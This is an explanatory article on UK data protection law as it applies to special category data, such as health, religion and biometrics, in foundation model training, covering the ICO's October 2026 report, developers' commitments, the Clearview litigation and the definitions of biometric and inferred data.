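# Special category personal data in foundation model training: what the UK ICO expects in 2026

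## Background: how models are trained and which UK rules apply

Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI models that are trained on very large and varied data and can be adapted to many tasks. Much of their training data comes from web scraping, the automated copying of content from websites, where people have written a great deal about their illnesses, politics and faith. UK law calls such information special category data and sets tighter limits on its use than on the use of other personal data. The regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the ICO secured changes in how ten AI developers handle personal data. The ICO also set out what it expects of developers, including on special category data.

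### From a blog post to a released model

In an invented example, Hannah Reeve, a teacher in Leeds, writes a blog post under her own name about learning that she has multiple sclerosis. In the post, which perhaps forty people read, she describes the scan, the drug her neurologist suggested and how her head teacher reacted to the news.

Some time later the blog is reached by a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each. The developer may run its own crawler or download an archive that another organisation has already gathered. Either way, the crawler saves Reeve's post because a link led there, not because anyone chose it. It also saves the web address, the date and whatever her friends have written in the comments.

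Next the developer cleans the collection with software that removes menus, adverts, near-duplicates and spam, and sorts pages by language. Some developers also mask strings with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers and email addresses, but this misses diagnoses, which have no such format. Reeve's post is fluent English prose, which quality filters are designed to keep.

Pretraining is the long and expensive stage. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After "I have multiple", the model might give "sclerosis" a probability of 0.6. The training program converts that into a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability (here about 0.51). It then adjusts the model's parameters, which number in the billions or more, to make the penalty slightly smaller next time. It repeats this over trillions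 of tokens, of which Reeve's post supplies perhaps a thousand. Afterwards the developer could delete the post and the model would still run. It is harder to say how much of the post survives in the parameters. Models can reproduce some of their training text word for word, which engineers call memorisation, but most pages leave no trace that anyone can read from the parameters.

A pretrained model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, the developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. These can include users' conversations with an earlier version. Suppose Reeve's brother pastes her post into a chatbot and asks how he can help. If the developer trains on that conversation, her diagnosis enters the training data a second time, now linked to his account, without her having any say.

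In the last stage, the developer releases the model. It may offer the model through an app or an interface that other businesses build on, in which case it can still filter the outputs or withdraw the model. It may instead publish the parameters for anyone to download, but then it can't recall the copies.

### Personal data, processing and controllers

The main rules are in the UK GDPR, the general data protection law the UK kept after leaving the EU, and the Data Protection Act 2018, which supplements it. They apply to personal data, which is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. Reeve's post is clearly personal data. Removing her name might not change that, because few teachers in Leeds received that diagnosis that month.

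In a 2026 case about the retailer DSG, the Court of Appeal considered who must be able to identify a person for data to count as personal. According to *Data Matters* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Bevan Brittan, attackers took transaction details from more than 5.6 million payment cards but could not get at information that identified the cardholders. DSG argued that the stolen details were therefore not personal data. The court disagreed, holding that what matters is whether the company holding the data can identify the person, regardless of what the attacker can do. If the same reasoning applies to training, a developer that strips names from its working copy but keeps the original crawl would struggle to call the working copy anonymous, but this is an inference because the case was about data security.

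Processing means almost anything someone does with personal data, including collecting, storing, altering, using and erasing it. Saving Reeve's post is processing even if a filter deletes it the next day. The controller is whoever decides why and how the processing happens, and it has the main legal duties. A developer that decides to build a training set is the controller for it. A cloud company that only stores the set on the developer's instructions is a processor, with lighter duties. An organisation that crawled the web for its own archive is also a controller. These rules apply even though Reeve put her post on the open web, because UK law has no general exemption for public information.

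### Two permissions for one post

Article 6 of the UK GDPR requires a lawful basis for every use of personal data. Most of the possible bases don't fit scraped pages. A developer can't realistically collect consent from millions of authors, has no contract with them, and has no legal duty or public task that requires it to train a model. Developers therefore usually claim the remaining basis, legitimate interests.

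The test for legitimate interests has three parts. The developer must have a genuine and lawful purpose. The processing must be necessary for that purpose, meaning that no reasonable and less intrusive method would achieve it. And the interests and rights of the people whose data is used must not override the developer's interests. In Reeve's case, the developer could easily meet the first part. For the second, it would have to explain why the model needs named patients' blogs when it could learn about multiple sclerosis from medical textbooks. The developer would probably answer that a model learns how people talk about illness only from people talking about it. The third part depends on factors such as what Reeve could reasonably have expected when she posted, how badly a leak would hurt her, and what the developer did to reduce that risk.

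The balance also depends on whether people could have known that their data would be used. In *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*, Almond (2024), writing as the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk, said that a consultation with over 200 responses had uncovered a serious lack of transparency about training data. The consultation also led the ICO to refine its position on the lawful basis for training on scraped data. Transparency affects the lawful basis because people cannot expect, or object to, a use they have never heard of, so a developer that does not disclose its sources weakens its own side of the balance.

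For most web content, the legal analysis could end with Article 6. Reeve's post is about her health, so Article 9 applies as well. Article 9 prohibits processing special category data unless one of its listed conditions is met. The developer therefore needs an Article 9 condition in addition to its lawful basis, and legitimate interests is not on the list. Without such a condition, processing the diagnosis is unlawful, however strong the developer's case under Article 6 and however careful its balancing of interests.

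In *Mind the gap*, Jameson, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, observes that no condition in Article 9 of the EU's GDPR fits model development neatly or generally, and that broad data collection is likely to bring in special category data. The UK's Article 9 derives from the EU text and has the same two-step structure, but UK and EU regulators sometimes interpret their versions differently.

### The ICO and the weight of its statements

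Until 2026 the regulator was the Information Commissioner, a corporation sole (an office that is itself a legal person), with the ICO as its staff. In March 2026 the minister Lord Leong told peers that the 2025 Act abolishes this office and transfers its functions to a new Information Commission, whose members take decisions collectively (Hansard, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations*, 2026). In July, Markson's *Ex-senior civil servant among seven new Information Commission NEDs* (2026) still placed the handover "later this year". By 19 October the Commission was the named respondent in a Court of Appeal case, according to Crane's *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* (2026). The initials ICO are still in everyday use.

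The ICO's powers transferred with its functions. It can demand information, inspect how an organisation handles data, order it to change or stop what it is doing, and fine it. According to Bevan Brittan, the 2025 Act also lets the ICO commission reports from approved outsiders, compel the production of documents and require individuals to attend interviews. These new powers may matter more than fines when the ICO is trying to find out what is in a training set. The maximum fine for breaching Article 6 or Article 9 is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 4% figure is higher once turnover exceeds £437.5 million, so it sets the maximum for the largest developers.

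Much of the ICO's work with AI companies does not lead to a formal order. In January 2026, the regulator said in *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) that its talks with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta had led to changes in their generative AI products. On 3 February, it confirmed formal investigations into X and X.AI over their AI system, Grok, after reports that people had used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. One question in the investigations is whether the companies built adequate safeguards into Grok's development.

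How far an ICO publication binds a developer depends on the type of document. Statutes and the UK GDPR bind everyone, and tribunals and courts decide what they mean if the ICO and a company disagree. A statutory code is a document that legislation requires the ICO to prepare and that goes before Parliament. Departing from a code is not in itself unlawful, but courts and tribunals must take the code into account where relevant. Guidance does not have this status. It sets out how the ICO interprets the law, and therefore how it is likely to act, and a company that ignores it risks having to show a tribunal that its own interpretation is better.

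A stated expectation is even less binding. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's Office response to the consultation series on generative AI*, published in December 2024, gave "clear views" on particular issues but left the fuller account of its expectations to its core guidance, which it promised to update later. It also warned that legislation then before Parliament might affect its positions. The expectations of October 2026 likewise create no new duties. They are useful because they show a developer what the ICO will ask about and which reading of the existing law it will start from, but a tribunal would go back to the statute.

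A statutory code would carry more weight. In *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*, the law firm Slaughter and May expected one on AI and automated decisions during 2026. At the end of May, the ICO (2026) still listed its AI code of practice as work for 2026/27.

### Developers based abroad

Most of the largest developers have their headquarters outside the UK, but the UK GDPR can still apply to them under Article 3. It covers processing in the context of a UK establishment, such as an office in London, wherever the processing takes place. It also covers a company with no UK establishment if the processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the UK, or to monitoring their behaviour there.

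If a developer sells a chatbot in the UK, UK data protection law fairly clearly covers its users' conversations. Whether the law covers scraped data is less clear. A developer could argue that copying the blog of someone who has never used its chatbot is unrelated to offering her a service, but the service is open to her, as it is to everyone in the UK. If a developer has no UK office or customers, the law applies only if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. The leading case on monitoring concerns Clearview AI.

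Clearview is a US company that scrapes faces from the public internet, converts each into a set of measurements and keeps them in a searchable database of tens of billions of images. Clients in policing and national security upload a photograph and get back likely matches. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice. In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO's decisions, held that the ICO had no jurisdiction.

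The Upper Tribunal, in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), reversed that result on 6 October. It read "behavioural monitoring" broadly. Automatic collection, sorting and storage can be enough, without a human watching anyone, if done with a view to possible later profiling, even by somebody else. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), a law firm's account, explains the tribunal's comparison with CCTV, which monitors as soon as it starts recording, whether or not anybody looks at the footage. The tribunal also held that a company can fall under the law because its processing relates to its customers' monitoring.

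It is doubtful how much of this applies to foundation models. The tribunal's definition depends on a "view to" profiling. Clearview stores faces so that a client can find a person again, whereas a developer that scrapes Reeve's blog wants English prose and has no particular interest in Reeve. The finding about customers may be more relevant, since a developer could supply a model to a business that uses it to profile people in the UK. Even then, someone would have to show that the original scraping related to that use. Ashfords call Clearview's activities "relatively niche" and leave the wider effect open.

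The ruling is also under appeal. The Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission in December 2025, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), and the Court of Appeal listed the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out three grounds of appeal, as the campaign group Privacy International describes them. One concerns work for foreign states, a defence few AI developers could use for ordinary training. The other two are whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour and whether its processing relates to its clients' monitoring. If Clearview won on both of these, the ICO would have much weaker grounds for regulating a developer with neither an office nor customers in the UK.

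### What changed in February 2026

Most of the remaining data protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force on 5 February 2026, as the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) confirmed. Much of the Act does not concern model training, and it is easy to overestimate the importance of the parts that do.

Bevan Brittan explain that the Act now defines scientific research broadly, as any work that can "reasonably be described as scientific", whoever funds it and whether or not it is done for profit. Some of the ordinary rules are relaxed for research, and the broad definition gives a company lab a better argument than before that part of its model development qualifies. The lab still has to show that the work is research, which is easier for a study of how models learn than for the routine production of a new chatbot.

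The Act also clarifies when an organisation may re-use personal data for a new purpose. This applies most directly to fine-tuning, since Reeve's brother typed his question to get an answer and the developer later wants to train on it. For transfers abroad, the destination country's protection used to have to be "essentially equivalent" to the UK's, but now it must be "not materially lower". That could help a developer whose UK arm sends conversations to data centres overseas. Since 19 June 2026, people have also had a right to complain directly to the controller, so Reeve could take her objection to the developer first.

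The Act also created a lawful basis called "recognised legitimate interests", which requires no balancing test. According to Bevan Brittan, it covers national security and defence, crime, safeguarding vulnerable people, and requests from bodies acting in the public interest. Training a commercial model is not on that list, so a developer relying on legitimate interests must still meet the ordinary three-part test. The Act also relaxed the rules on automated decisions, but this change applies to the use of a finished system, not to training, and the tighter rules remain for decisions based on special category data. The Act added no Article 9 condition for training AI, so a developer that wants to keep Reeve's diagnosis in its training set must rely on a condition written for another purpose.

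## What the ICO's October 2026 report expects and what ten developers promised

On 8 October 2026 the ICO published its report on foundation models, *Building trust and transparency into generative AI development*. The same day it announced the changes by ten developers and opened a call for evidence on AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. Jameson lists the report's five topics as transparency, lawful basis, people's rights, whether models contain personal data, and special category data.

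Journalists covered the general duties and the companies' promises in some detail but wrote very little about special category data. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026), an article on a technology news site, mentions that the ICO took a position on how developers can use such data lawfully but does not describe that position. The ICO's specific expectations are therefore harder to establish than its general ones, though the statute settles some questions.

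### The position on special category data

A developer that has scraped Hannah Reeve's blog post would look in the ICO's text for an Article 9 condition it could rely on. It would also want to know whether it matters that nobody set out to collect her diagnosis, and which records the ICO will ask to see.

Poireault's (2026) *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* doesn't name a condition for using special category data, and neither do Stan, DIGIT or *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*, a news item from the specialist publisher Privacy Laws & Business. DIGIT's phrase, "how special category data can be used lawfully", implies that the ICO thinks lawful use is possible in some cases, but a general web scrape may not be one of them. A company that trains a diagnostic model on the records of patients who explicitly agreed is also using special category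 data, and there is little doubt about its condition.

Six days after publication, Jameson put the topic under the heading "a known problem without a solution". The ICO probably hasn't named a condition that covers ordinary scraping, since the heading would be odd if it had. But this evidence is too weak to support a compliance case in either direction, because it rests on one lawyer's heading and the sentence beneath it is about the EU's version of Article 9.

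Developers have most to gain from a lenient reading of the rules on incidental collection, which means gathering special category data without seeking it. EU regulators have drafted an approach under which some incidental collection may fall outside the Article 9 prohibition. Jameson found that UK and EU guidance broadly agree but treat special category data differently, so a developer can't assume that the ICO accepts the EU draft. That difference alone doesn't show which regulator is stricter. The wording of the UK's Article 9 doesn't obviously help developers, because it prohibits the processing itself and has no exception for unintended processing.

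A developer can act with some confidence only on documentation, because the main duties are statutory and predate the report. Article 5 requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies. In practice, the developer must choose its Article 9 condition before it starts and be able to produce its reasoning. Most of the substantial public interest conditions in the Data Protection Act also require an "appropriate policy document", a short written account of how the developer follows the data protection principles and how long it keeps the data.

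Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any large-scale processing of special category data. The developer describes what it plans to do and why it needs to, identifies the risks to people and sets out how it will address them. If a high risk remains, Article 36 requires the developer to consult the ICO before it begins. A developer would find it hard to persuade the ICO that its processing isn't "large-scale" because special category data is a tiny share of its crawl. If one page in a thousand reveals a named person's health, politics or faith, a crawl of three billion pages holds three million such pages.

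Jameson also found that UK and EU documentation requirements differ. The ICO may therefore want more records than this statutory minimum, or records in another form, but the minimum still applies.

### The four general duties

According to Poireault, the ICO told developers who train models on personal data that they must identify a lawful basis, provide meaningful transparency, enable people to exercise their rights, and show that they have safeguards that materially reduce risk. In its guidance, the ICO normally uses "must" for legal requirements, "should" for good practice and "could" for options. All four duties have a basis in the UK GDPR, but the ICO often only recommends how to fulfil them, and at some points it has left the answer open.

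The lawful basis is the most familiar of the four. A developer that relies on legitimate interests needs to work through the three-part test in a document usually called a legitimate interests assessment. The statute doesn't mention this document, but without one a developer would struggle to prove that it had weighed the interests involved. The assessment covers only Article 6.

Article 14 is more specific about transparency than the word "meaningful" might suggest. When a controller gets data from somewhere other than the person, as with scraping, it must tell people certain things, including its purposes, its lawful basis, the kinds of data it holds, where the data came from and what rights they have. A developer that cannot contact millions of bloggers without disproportionate effort may publish the information instead. Reeve would then have to find the notice on the website of a company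 she may never have dealt with.

The notice also has to be informative. If it only refers to "publicly available information from the internet", Reeve can't tell whether the developer is likely to have her blog. In December 2024, Almond suggested that developers could provide "accessible and specific" information about the data they use. Developers can choose another way to inform people, but they still have to do it. A developer that follows the suggestion might list the largest sites in its crawl, the dates of collection and the kinds of page it excluded.

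The third duty is to give people a workable way to use their rights. Reeve may ask whether a developer holds her data, demand a copy, object to its use and in some circumstances have it erased. She has no user account, so she can't make these requests to a developer that only accepts them through one. According to *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026), the ICO accepts that nobody has resolved how to remove a person's details from a model that has already trained on them, although this is one of the main things people will request.

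The fourth duty is probably the most demanding, because a developer has to "show" that its safeguards work, and listing them is not enough. Suppose a developer runs its filter on a thousand web pages on which named people describe their illnesses. If the filter removes 40, it has cut the risk by 4%, which is hardly material. If it removes 900, the case is much better, but the same 10% failure rate across the three million pages in the earlier example would leave 300,000 in the training set. None of the four news accounts gives a threshold, and the ICO may not have set one.

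One of the ICO's concerns is that outsiders can extract training data from a model. Poireault reports that the regulator pointed to growing evidence that this is feasible. Its examples of sensitive information were email signatures, passwords and API keys, the codes that one program uses to gain access to another. These are sensitive because an attacker could use them, but they are mostly not special category data under Article 9, so a safeguard that blocks them may do nothing for Reeve. A developer's claim to "filter sensitive data" is therefore unclear unless the developer specifies which kind.

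### Technical difficulty and the "boundaries of the law"

Privacy Laws & Business quotes the ICO's report as acknowledging that the way developers now train foundation models creates "technical challenges" for complying with data protection law and with data protection by design, the Article 25 duty to build safeguards into a system from the start. The ICO adds that it is "proactively raising these boundaries of the law with Government", since resolving these issues will require industry, regulators and ministers to work together.

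Heaton's example, removing someone from a trained model, is one such challenge. Another is presumably that a crawler copies a page before any person or program has checked what is on it.

"Boundaries of the law" could mean places where the law is unclear, or places where it is clear but developers can't comply. The ICO could address unclear law by publishing guidance, without involving ministers. Its decision to go to the Government suggests that at least some of the problems involve clear requirements developers can't meet, and that the ICO doubts it can solve these through interpretation.

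Technical difficulty affects some duties more than others. Article 25 requires "appropriate" measures that take account of the state of the art, the cost and the risk to people, so a developer can argue that no better filter existed at a reasonable price. That argument gets weaker as technology improves. Privacy Laws & Business quotes the ICO as expecting privacy-enhancing technologies "to continue to mature", so a safeguard that was appropriate in 2026 may no longer be appropriate in 2028. Article 9's conditions do not vary with the state of the art or the cost, so a developer cannot meet them by showing that no better filter was available.

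Ministers could change this without a new Act of Parliament. Section 10 of the Data Protection Act 2018 allows them to add conditions for special category data by regulations, which both Houses must approve. They could in principle add a condition for training AI models, with safeguards attached. The ICO has stopped short of asking for one in its published statements. A broad condition would also draw the European Commission's attention, because personal data flows freely from the EU to the UK only while the Commission considers UK protection adequate.

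For now, developers depend on the ICO's restraint. Poireault quotes its promise to remain "pragmatic, evidence-based and proportionate", and it is unlikely to start fining companies for difficulties it has just acknowledged. But individuals such as Reeve could still bring their own claims for compensation, and the court would apply Article 9 as it stands.

### How the ICO reached this point

The report follows nearly three years of work, during most of which special category data received little attention. In January 2024, the ICO opened a series of five consultations on generative AI, covering the lawful basis for scraping, the purposes of processing, accuracy, people's rights, and who counts as the controller.

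The ICO published the results of its generative AI consultation in December 2024. Slaughter and May's *ICO gen AI consultation response* explains that the regulator had hardened its view of legitimate interests. Respondents had told it that alternatives to scraping were viable, such as licensing data directly from individuals, and the ICO now expected developers to provide evidence that other ways of collecting data were unsuitable. In its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024), the ICO also expected developers to test whether their transparency measures worked. Some developers had pointed to their licence terms as a safeguard. The ICO would accept these only if the developer could show that the terms contained effective data protection requirements and that customers followed them.

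The response did not examine special category data, so a developer could have met every expectation in it without satisfying Article 9. The alternatives to scraping that the ICO raised under Article 6 would often solve the Article 9 problem too. For example, a developer that licenses a diary from the woman who wrote it can ask at the same time for her explicit consent, which is an Article 9 condition. But these alternatives would yield far less text, which is presumably why developers scrape.

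In June 2025, the ICO published a strategy on AI and on biometrics, which recognises people by physical traits such as faces. Mondaq's *UK Information Commissioner’s Office launches AI and biometrics strategy*, a commentary by lawyers, reported that the strategy referred explicitly to special category data in foundation models. The lawyers took this as a sign that the ICO might examine compliance with Article 9 closely. They distinguished developers that use such data knowingly, for instance in health care, from those that gather it incidentally in a large dataset. They called it "a matter of debate" which condition might apply to incidental use, and said it would help if the ICO clarified this.

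Ministers also wanted clarity. In January 2026 the Technology Secretary and the Business Secretary wrote to the Information Commissioner, asking for a plan, by the end of May, for enabling safe innovation with AI. The ICO replied on 29 May, reporting progress on its 2025 strategy and promising businesses "greater regulatory certainty" over the following year. The October report's subtitle also refers to "our work to create regulatory certainty". If Jameson's heading is a fair description, the lawyers who had asked about incidental collection got little of that certainty.

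### The supervision programme

The commitments came out of a programme to supervise foundation model developers. Stan reports that the ICO set it up in 2025 and chose eleven companies based on the risk that they would break the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data. Higher-risk data presumably includes special category data, although Stan does not define the term. Ten of the eleven are Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, Stability AI is known for generating images, and DeepSeek is a Chinese company that publishes its models' parameters. Mistral in France and Alibaba in China, which also publish widely used models, are not among these ten.

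Stan also writes that the changes followed "two years of scrutiny", but the programme began in 2025, at most about 21 months before October 2026. The longer figure probably includes the ICO's work in 2024, before the programme had a name. In June 2024, at the ICO's request, Meta paused a plan to train on UK users' Facebook and Instagram posts. LinkedIn suspended similar training that September after the ICO raised concerns.

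The eleventh company was Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. The ICO paused its supervisory work on xAI after opening its formal investigation into Grok at the start of 2026. That investigation was still under way in October.

It makes sense for the ICO not to negotiate with a company it is investigating, but as a result xAI has made no public commitments on training data. The investigation itself started from Grok's outputs. This is unfortunate for Article 9 purposes because xAI has used posts on X for training, and people on X constantly discuss politics, often under their own names. Political opinions are special category data. The ICO could use its formal investigative powers to establish how much of this data reached Grok.

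### What the ten developers promised

As a group, the ten developers have made or promised these changes: clearer information, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. The ICO's announcement, as reported in the press, does not distinguish companies that have already made changes from those that have only promised them. Privacy Laws & Business gives details only for Apple and Anthropic.

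| Developer | Reported change | Stage | Bearing on special category data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Updating its privacy documentation and legitimate interests assessment with details of its purposes in using training data, its safety measures and its exclusion filters | Promised | Possible, depending on what the filters exclude |
| Anthropic | Updating its privacy policy for non-users to explain its separate purposes across model development | Under way or complete | None directly; transparency only |
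| Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI | Covered by the three general kinds of change, with no company-level detail in Privacy Laws & Business | Made or promised | Unknown |

Anthropic's policy for non-users would cover Reeve, who has never opened an account but whose data might be in a training set. Under the change, Anthropic explains the purposes for which it uses personal data at each stage of development. This matters for the lawful basis because necessity depends on the purpose. A developer might need a wide range of prose for pretraining but have no need for named people's medical histories when it fine-tunes a model to write computer code. If it gives "developing AI" as its purpose for everything, nobody can check whether the data is necessary at each stage. But a better explanation does not change what the company collects, so it would not affect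 whether Reeve's diagnosis is in the training set.

Apple's commitment to describe its exclusion filters is more relevant to special category data. These filters are rules that keep certain material out of a training set. Filtering out patient forums and personal health blogs would reduce the amount of special category data, but filtering out bank card numbers would not, and Privacy Laws & Business does not report which kind of filter Apple means. The account also mentions no commitment to strengthen the filters. Apple may not publish all of the description, because companies usually keep their legitimate interests assessments private and show them to the regulator on request.

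Neither company is reported to have committed to naming an Article 9 condition or collecting less special category data. Apple's assessment falls under Article 6. One of the other eight developers may have promised something more relevant. "Tougher assessments of safeguards" could include testing how much health data remains after filtering, but it could equally mean only more paperwork.

In January, the ICO said the results of earlier changes by Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta included companies stopping data processing until they could meet their legal obligations. Such a pause does more for the people concerned than any change the October coverage describes for a particular company, but it may not last. Meta resumed its plan three months after pausing it in 2024, having made it simpler for users to object.

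### The case for and against negotiated commitments

Negotiating with companies has a weakness, because a commitment to the ICO has no legal force of its own. If Apple never updates its documents, the ICO cannot penalise it for breaking a promise and would still have to prove that Apple had broken data protection law. Under competition law, by contrast, the Competition and Markets Authority can accept formal commitments from a company and go to court if the company doesn't keep them.

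Outsiders also have little to check. When a regulator issues an enforcement notice, it has to state what the company did wrong and what it must now do, and the company can appeal in public. The ICO has instead announced that ten companies are improving, and for eight of them the press accounts don't show whether the changes are serious or cosmetic. A sceptic would add that companies in a negotiation tend to concede what is easiest, and rewriting a privacy notice is much easier than removing health data from a crawl and training again. The ministers' letter adds to the suspicion, because the ICO was answering a request to support innovation while it was deciding how hard to press the developers.

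The ICO defends its approach by citing what the talks achieved. Stan and DIGIT quote Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, as saying that the regulator had "secured real commitments" to help people understand and control how developers use their data. According to Poireault, the ICO will keep working with developers that "engage constructively" and will intervene where organisations "expose people to avoidable harm or proceed without adequate safeguards". The Grok investigation makes the threat to intervene credible, at least for harm as visible as sexualised images of real people.

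Speed is another argument for seeking promises from developers rather than fining them. An updated privacy policy can be online within weeks. By contrast, more than four years after the ICO fined Clearview, the two sides were still arguing in the Court of Appeal about whether UK law applies. A developer with Google's or Amazon's money could fight as long, and would train several generations of models in that time.

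The ICO's approach of engaging with developers seems reasonable for transparency. The law leaves room for judgement about how to inform people, most developers have little reason to resist, and ten companies moving together set a norm that others can copy. The approach is much less suited to Article 9, because the ICO and a developer cannot agree to lift a statutory prohibition or create a condition that the legislation lacks. This may be why the ICO has taken the Article 9 problem to the Government.

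How well the commitments work will also depend on monitoring. The ICO says it is monitoring the developers' progress, but neither Poireault nor DIGIT reports a deadline, a measure of success or a date for the next public update. Anyone can compare Anthropic's new policy for non-users with the old one, but only the ICO can compare Apple's assessment with its filters. If Apple were reluctant, the ICO would need to use its powers to demand documents and technical information.

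### The statutory code on AI

The ICO is late with its statutory code on AI, which would carry more weight than the October report. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported that the ICO promised in its 2025 strategy a code on AI and automated decision-making within the next year, that is, by June 2026. The code was to cover transparency and explainability, bias and discrimination, and rights and redress, so that organisations would know how to "deploy" AI. On that description, the code was mainly for organisations that use AI systems, and special category data in training sets was not one of its main subjects.

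The legal duty to write the code is wider. Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require a code on processing personal data in both the development and use of AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Act (Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making)*. They also call for guidance on children's data. "Development" includes training, so the ICO can address Article 9 in the code. It could say which existing conditions it thinks a developer might use and what evidence it would accept, but a new condition would need legislation.

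There has been little visible progress since then. In spring 2026, Reed Smith's *ICO’s AI code of practice on the horizon* found no indication of when a draft would appear. The ICO was consulting on separate, non-binding guidance about automated decisions until 29 May, and Reed Smith expected the responses to feed into the code. In mid-August, Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) still described the code as in preparation and advised companies to start assessing their use of AI without waiting for it. A few days later, Figueiredo's *UK privacy regulator eyes bigger AI role with statutory code, sandbox* (2026) reported that the ICO was also scoping research on AI's impact on children, which would inform the code.

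The call for evidence on AI agents closed on 20 November. The ICO has said that the responses will also support the code, so a draft that takes account of them is unlikely to appear before 2027. Developers may get other guidance sooner. Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth*, from February 2026, records a commitment to new guidance on data protection by design, a duty that the ICO now acknowledges is technically hard to meet in training. Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026*, published on 2 November, includes an article on what to expect from the code.

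## What counts as special category data in a training set

A developer needs to know which pages in its crawl Article 9 covers before it can choose an Article 9 condition or judge how well a filter works. Hannah Reeve's blog post is clearly covered because she states her diagnosis in it. But a crawl also contains surnames, wedding pictures and questions about headaches, from which a reader might guess somebody's ethnicity, sexuality or health. The ICO and the EU's highest court disagree about when the possibility of such a guess is enough for Article 9 to apply.

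### The nine categories

The list below follows *What is special category data?*, the ICO's detailed guidance. Article 9 covers data "revealing" some of these categories and data "concerning" others.

| Category | Required link | Invented example from a crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Data revealing it | A family history in which the writer describes her Punjabi grandparents |
| Political opinions | Data revealing them | A signed post backing a party |
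| Religious or philosophical beliefs | Data revealing them | A parish newsletter naming the people about to be confirmed |
| Trade union membership | Data revealing it | A branch's list of its officers |
| Genetic data | Separate definition | DNA test results that someone posted under a real name |
| Biometric data | Used for identification | A database of face templates |
| Health | Data concerning it | Reeve's post |
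| Sex life | Data concerning it | A columnist's account of her affair |
| Sexual orientation | Data concerning it | A coming-out post |

Only these nine categories count as special category data. Ministers can add to the list by regulations under the 2025 Act, but they can't use that power to remove any of the nine.

None of the categories has a minimum level of seriousness. The ICO counts a broken leg as health data, even though most people would be far more guarded about a mental illness. Health data also covers past conditions and the risk of future ones. A GP appointment doesn't by itself reveal anything about a person's health, since it may be a check-up, but an invoice for a series of physiotherapy sessions does.

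Criminal offence data falls under Article 10, separately from the special categories in Article 9, and includes allegations and proceedings as well as convictions. A private company may use it only where UK law authorises it, which in practice means meeting a condition in Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018. A local newspaper's report of a shoplifting case falls under Article 10. If the report mentions the defendant's heroin addiction, it also falls under Article 9, and the developer has to satisfy both.

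Bank details, passwords and home addresses aren't special category data, however private people consider them. The ICO explains that the listed categories are closely tied to fundamental rights, such as freedom of religion and freedom from discrimination, and that financial data doesn't raise the same issues. The categories don't rank data by how much harm a leak could do, since a thief can do more with a card number than with its owner's religion.

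### Faces and voices

A dataset with a billion photographs of people may contain no biometric data. Under Article 4(14), personal data becomes biometric only through "specific technical processing" of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, and the result must allow or confirm that person's unique identification. According to the ICO, this usually means creating a digital template from the image and using it for automated matching. A template is a set of measurements, like those in Clearview's database, that is nearly the same for any two photographs of the same person. Article 9 also requires a specific purpose, covering biometric data only when the controller uses it to identify someone uniquely.

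Ordinary training of an image generator doesn't appear to meet either requirement. In one common method, the training program adds random noise to a wedding photograph and the model learns to predict the noise. The model gets better at drawing brides, but the developer never creates a template of this bride to compare with other pictures. Face detection also differs from face recognition, because a detector marks where a face is, perhaps so that the developer can blur it, without working out whose it is.

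Other steps in preparing a dataset come closer to unique identification. To limit how many pictures of any one celebrity the model sees, a developer would need to group the photographs by person. If it does this by computing and matching face templates, that is probably unique identification, even if it never attaches a name. The same applies to an opt-out tool that lets people upload a selfie to find their own pictures. Both measures are meant to protect people, but the developer would be creating special category data to carry them out.

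Whether a voice recording counts as special category biometric data also depends on how the developer processes it. Training a model to transcribe speech requires no voice template. A system that labels who is speaking in a podcast does compare voices, and if it follows one speaker across many recordings, it is hard to describe as anything but identification. Voice cloning is harder to classify. The developer extracts a numerical profile of a person's voice, which could identify them, but uses it to generate speech, so it could argue that the profile is biometric data outside Article 9. The ICO's guidance leaves little room for this argument, because it treats most uses of biometric data to learn something about a person, or to treat them differently, as identification. A developer that disagrees should record its reasons and evidence in its impact assessment.

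### The ICO's test for inferences

The ICO first asks whether the information itself clearly reveals something specific about one of the categories. Its example is a statement that Mr X is married to Mr Y, which reveals both men's sexual orientation. Less clear information counts as special category data only if the controller intends to infer something linked to one of the categories, or intends to treat someone differently because of such an inference. It doesn't matter how confident the controller is, or whether the inference is right.

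The ICO gives the example of a social media user who posts that she is at a place of worship. Her post alone is unlikely to be special category data, since people visit such places for many reasons. But if the platform infers her religion from the post and shows her different adverts, it is processing special category data.

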